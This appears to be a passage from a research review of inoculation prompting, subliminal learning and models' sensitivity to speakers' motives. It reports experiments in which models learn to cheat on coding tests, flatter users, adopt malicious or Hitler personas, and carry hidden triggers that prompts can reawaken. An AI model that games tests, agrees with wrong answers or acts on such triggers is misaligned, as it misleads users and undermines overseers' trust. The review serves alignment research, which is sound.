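In a simple example from Tan and colleagues, every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to do both. They added "You always respond in Spanish" to each example and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. When a neutral prompt then asked it to be concise, it answered in capitalised English 75% of the time. Trained with an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in ordinary Spanish 96% of the time. No training example showed either combination. The result depends on the test prompt, though, and the first figure was 35% under a slightly different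 neutral prompt.

The method also reduces emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples almost eliminated misaligned answers from GPT-4.1 in ordinary use, and the model still wrote insecure code. The same sentence also worked when the examples showed cheating on tasks or odd taste, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

A prompt saying that the assistant's code often had a subtle error prevented most of the misalignment. A nearly identical prompt that did not mention errors had no such effect, so the result depended on the prompt's wording.

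Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method in four settings. They also measured how strongly each candidate prompt brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, and checked whether this predicted how well the prompt worked as an inoculation.

| Training examples | Unwanted lesson | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that pass the one visible test by hard-coding its answer | Cheat on tests | 0.57 |
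| Restaurant reviews, where only those mentioning ambience score highly | Judge reviews by ambience | 0.90 |
| Maths conversations in which the user is always right | Agree with the user | 0.57 |
| Replies on Reddit that are persuasive but abusive | Be abusive | 0.69 |

Every training example in the coding setting showed cheating, but with two of the four inoculation prompts, the small model Qwen-2-7B solved more problems properly than before training, probably because it learned to follow instructions and write valid code. The method can also reduce reliance on an incidental feature. In the restaurant setting, the instruction stated that reviews mentioning ambience score higher, and after training the model relied on ambience much less.

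The method is brittle. In the maths setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". The method also requires developers to know beforehand what could go wrong, and in early experiments it seemed to work less well with longer training.

### Intentions or surprise

The reason for the behaviour may not matter to the model. Tan and colleagues suggest that a prompt which already accounts for an answer leaves training less to change. Fine-tuning reduces

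loss = −log p

where p is the probability the model gives to the demonstrated answer. If the answer is a single word, training pushes up that word's score with a force proportional to 1 − p. If insecure code has a probability of 0.01 after an ordinary request, the push is 0.99. If a prompt asking for insecure code raises the probability to 0.9, the push is only 0.1, and the model has less need for a general change such as becoming malicious.

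The correlations in the table support this, because the prompts that made the behaviour more likely beforehand tended to inoculate better. Tan and colleagues also tested it with a made-up association. They first trained a model to speak German when its prompt said "You are Alice" and Spanish when it said "You are Bob", and then fine-tuned it on German answers. When those answers were paired with "You are Alice", the model still spoke Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, so that the model had not learned to expect German from Alice, the same prompt did not help, and the model spoke German as Bob too. A similar experiment with capital letters gave a weaker result.

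None of the prompts made Qwen-2-7B cheat on the coding tests before training, yet several of them inoculated it, which does not fit this explanation so neatly. A prompt might raise the probability of cheating from one in a million to one in ten thousand, which would reduce the pressure slightly without showing up in a sample, but nobody has shown that this happened.

An account based on intentions makes many of the same predictions, since evidence that someone already expects does not change their beliefs. The two accounts differ over the malicious-assistant prompt. A security teacher's request gives an innocent reason for insecure code, while the prompt gives a malicious one. Both make the code less surprising, and both reduce the spread of misalignment. This favours the explanation based on pressure, although one could reply that the model learns to be malicious only when asked.

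*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a more direct attempt to change how a model interprets bad behaviour. The researchers trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating on coding tests as compatible with being a well-behaved assistant. The documents did not prevent the misalignment that followed when the model learned to cheat. Perhaps the model never believed them deeply enough, but a general belief that cheating is harmless evidently did not have the protective effect of a prompt attached to each example.

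Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, offer an even simpler explanation for part of the effect. If every training example begins with the same text, a model can learn to show the trained behavior only after that text, whatever the text means. They found signs of this across seven experimental setups. Varying the wording reduced the problem but often weakened the inoculation too. This explanation cannot account for the whole effect, because irrelevant prompts worked much less well in experiments by both Tan's and Wichers's groups.

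Good evidence shows that context changes what models learn from training. But none of these experiments tests whether a model infers an intention to teach, because none varies whether someone chose the examples as lessons. To test that, researchers could label identical conversations either as a teacher's selection or as a record of ordinary use. They would first have to check that the answers were equally probable under both labels, to rule out a difference in probability as the reason for any difference in how the models generalised.

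### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

An inoculated model can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the one from its training. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. All 90 questions requested an unusual answer format. When researchers asked the model its name and requested the same format, it said "Hitler" 31% of the time. After inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten trained copies did so at most 1% of the time.

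Restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought back the Hitler persona in many cases, even though it forbids such personas. A different inoculation prompt left a much narrower trigger, so the severity of the problem varies.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result from an earlier stage of training, using prompts that contain an invented word. Negating a prompt often still produced misaligned behaviour, because the model responded more to the word than to the sentence's meaning. A learner who had understood the purpose of the examples would not confuse an instruction with its opposite. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts bring back more of the behaviour when they put the model into an internal state closer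 to the one the inoculation prompt produces.

### Results and use in 2026

Other researchers have reproduced the main effect. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, three models with 6.9 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 6.6–7.3% of the time without inoculation and 0.2–0.3% with it. Prompts that asked for the bad behaviour again reduced misaligned answers more than placebo prompts did.

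The results are weaker in reinforcement learning, where a model produces its own answers and training rewards the ones that score well. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo-7B on coding tasks with six different prompts, some of which permitted cheating. On two of their tests, misalignment was highest with inoculation prompts, the opposite of what they had hoped. They ran each version only once and saw little misalignment overall, so the study failed to reproduce the benefit more than it showed harm. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), an inoculated model still cheated on 23–45% of coding tasks, depending on the prompt, compared with 49.8% for an ordinary model under the prompt that matched its training.

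Suppressing a behaviour also does not teach a better one. A model that agrees with a user's wrong answer should learn to correct it, but *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected wrong answers on a redesigned version of the maths task.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has nevertheless used the method in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup safeguard for Claude Mythos Preview. Dubiński and colleagues tried to approximate such training more closely by training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's. Restoring the inoculation prompt then produced 11.6% misaligned answers instead of 21.6%, and prompts that were merely similar or opposite to it produced none. Other models benefited less consistently.

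Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, mix in clean examples with varied prompts to narrow the trigger and protect the behaviour developers want to keep. Africa and Holmes replace the English instruction with a new token that users can't type, and remove it before release. In their test on reckless advice about extreme sports, a Qwen model trained with Dymkiewicz's method gave misaligned answers 32% of the time when someone typed the original English instruction, compared with 0.1% for one trained with the new token. The token hides the behaviour without deleting it, and an attacker with access to a model's weights could recover much of it in two of the three models tested. The token also failed to prevent sycophancy or harassment.

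### Traits that pass through numbers

A model can also learn a trait that nobody meant to teach and that no reader could find in the examples. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how researchers instruct one model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a second model on the lists, which never mention cats, and it sometimes shows a preference for cats too.

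Tan and colleagues repeated this with about 30,000 lists from a copy of GPT-4.1 instructed to love owls. When asked for its favourite animal, ordinary GPT-4.1 output "owl" about 10% of the time, and GPT-4.1 trained on the lists did so 25% of the time.

Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed on only when both models came from the same base model. This suggests that training on one model's outputs moves a near-copy towards that model's internal settings, including some unrelated to the task. If the numbers carried a message about owls in the ordinary sense, a different model should have been able to learn it too. Researchers call the model that generates the numbers the teacher, but it does not generate them in order to teach.

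*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If so, subliminal learning would be a less general risk. But OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so this explanation is hard to check for GPT-4.1.

Inoculation also worked here, but the results don't suggest that the model understood motives. Telling the model during training that it loved owls stopped the preference from passing on, and so did telling it that it hated owls, but telling it that it loved birds did not. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to give the word "owl" more weight, and any mention of owls could account for that extra weight.

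### Noticing why someone says something

Language models may still respond to a speaker's motives when they read a message, even if training on examples does not depend on inferring motives. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, using a game designed for people. Two players estimate how many more blue circles than yellow ones a picture contains. The second player's pictures are harder but have the same answers. After making a first guess, the second player sees a number that is either advice from the first player or the first player's own answer, which the second has "spied".

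GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now several generations old, changed their guesses more after spying on another player's answer than after receiving advice. People also moved slightly further towards a spied answer (37% of the way) than towards advice (34%). The models relied on the other player more when the two shared a reward than when they competed. But when the models reasoned step by step before answering, they usually moved more than 60% of the way, much further than people did.

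The models therefore gave deliberate communication less weight than incidental information, whereas a child gives a teacher's demonstration more. Both can be right, because a teacher wants to help and a rival may not. Wu and colleagues compare the models with a formula for what a speaker wants from a listener's action a:

R_joint(a) = λR_L(a) + (1 − λ)R_S(a)

R_L is the listener's reward and R_S is the speaker's. λ is the same kind of weight as in *Beyond Skepticism*, ranging from 0 for a selfish speaker to 1 for an ideal teacher.

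For example, suppose a buyer thinks a flat is equally likely to be a good or a bad purchase, and an agent who knows which it is recommends it. If λ is 1, the agent would recommend only a good flat, so the buyer can be certain it is good. If λ is 0 and the agent earns a commission, he would recommend a good or a bad flat, so her estimate stays at 1/2. If she thinks the two kinds of agent are equally common, she should put the probability that the flat is good at 2/3.

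In short scenarios about finance, property and medicine, Wu and colleagues varied the speaker's closeness to the listener and the speaker's payment for a recommendation. Models that answered directly judged the recommendations much as people did, with correlations above 0.9. Models trained to reason at length did somewhat worse, at 0.64–0.87. On 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, the models' judgements hardly followed the formula (correlations below 0.2), but they came closer when the models were prompted to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives. The models could evidently use a motive when the text stated it plainly, but often failed to consider it when other details surrounded it.

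More recent work looks at models that act for a user. *Under the Influence* (2026) treats teaching and manipulation as two kinds of persuasion, the first well-meant and the second not, which a careful listener has to tell apart. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) sets out a test in which a user pushes a model to change its answer, sometimes from right to wrong and sometimes from wrong to right. This separates good judgement from a general readiness to give in. A model that gives in 60% of the time in both cases will accept many corrections but cannot tell them from manipulation. A model that accepts 80% of the corrections and 20% of the false claims can tell them apart, though it might be judging the claims by what it already knows rather than by what the user intends.
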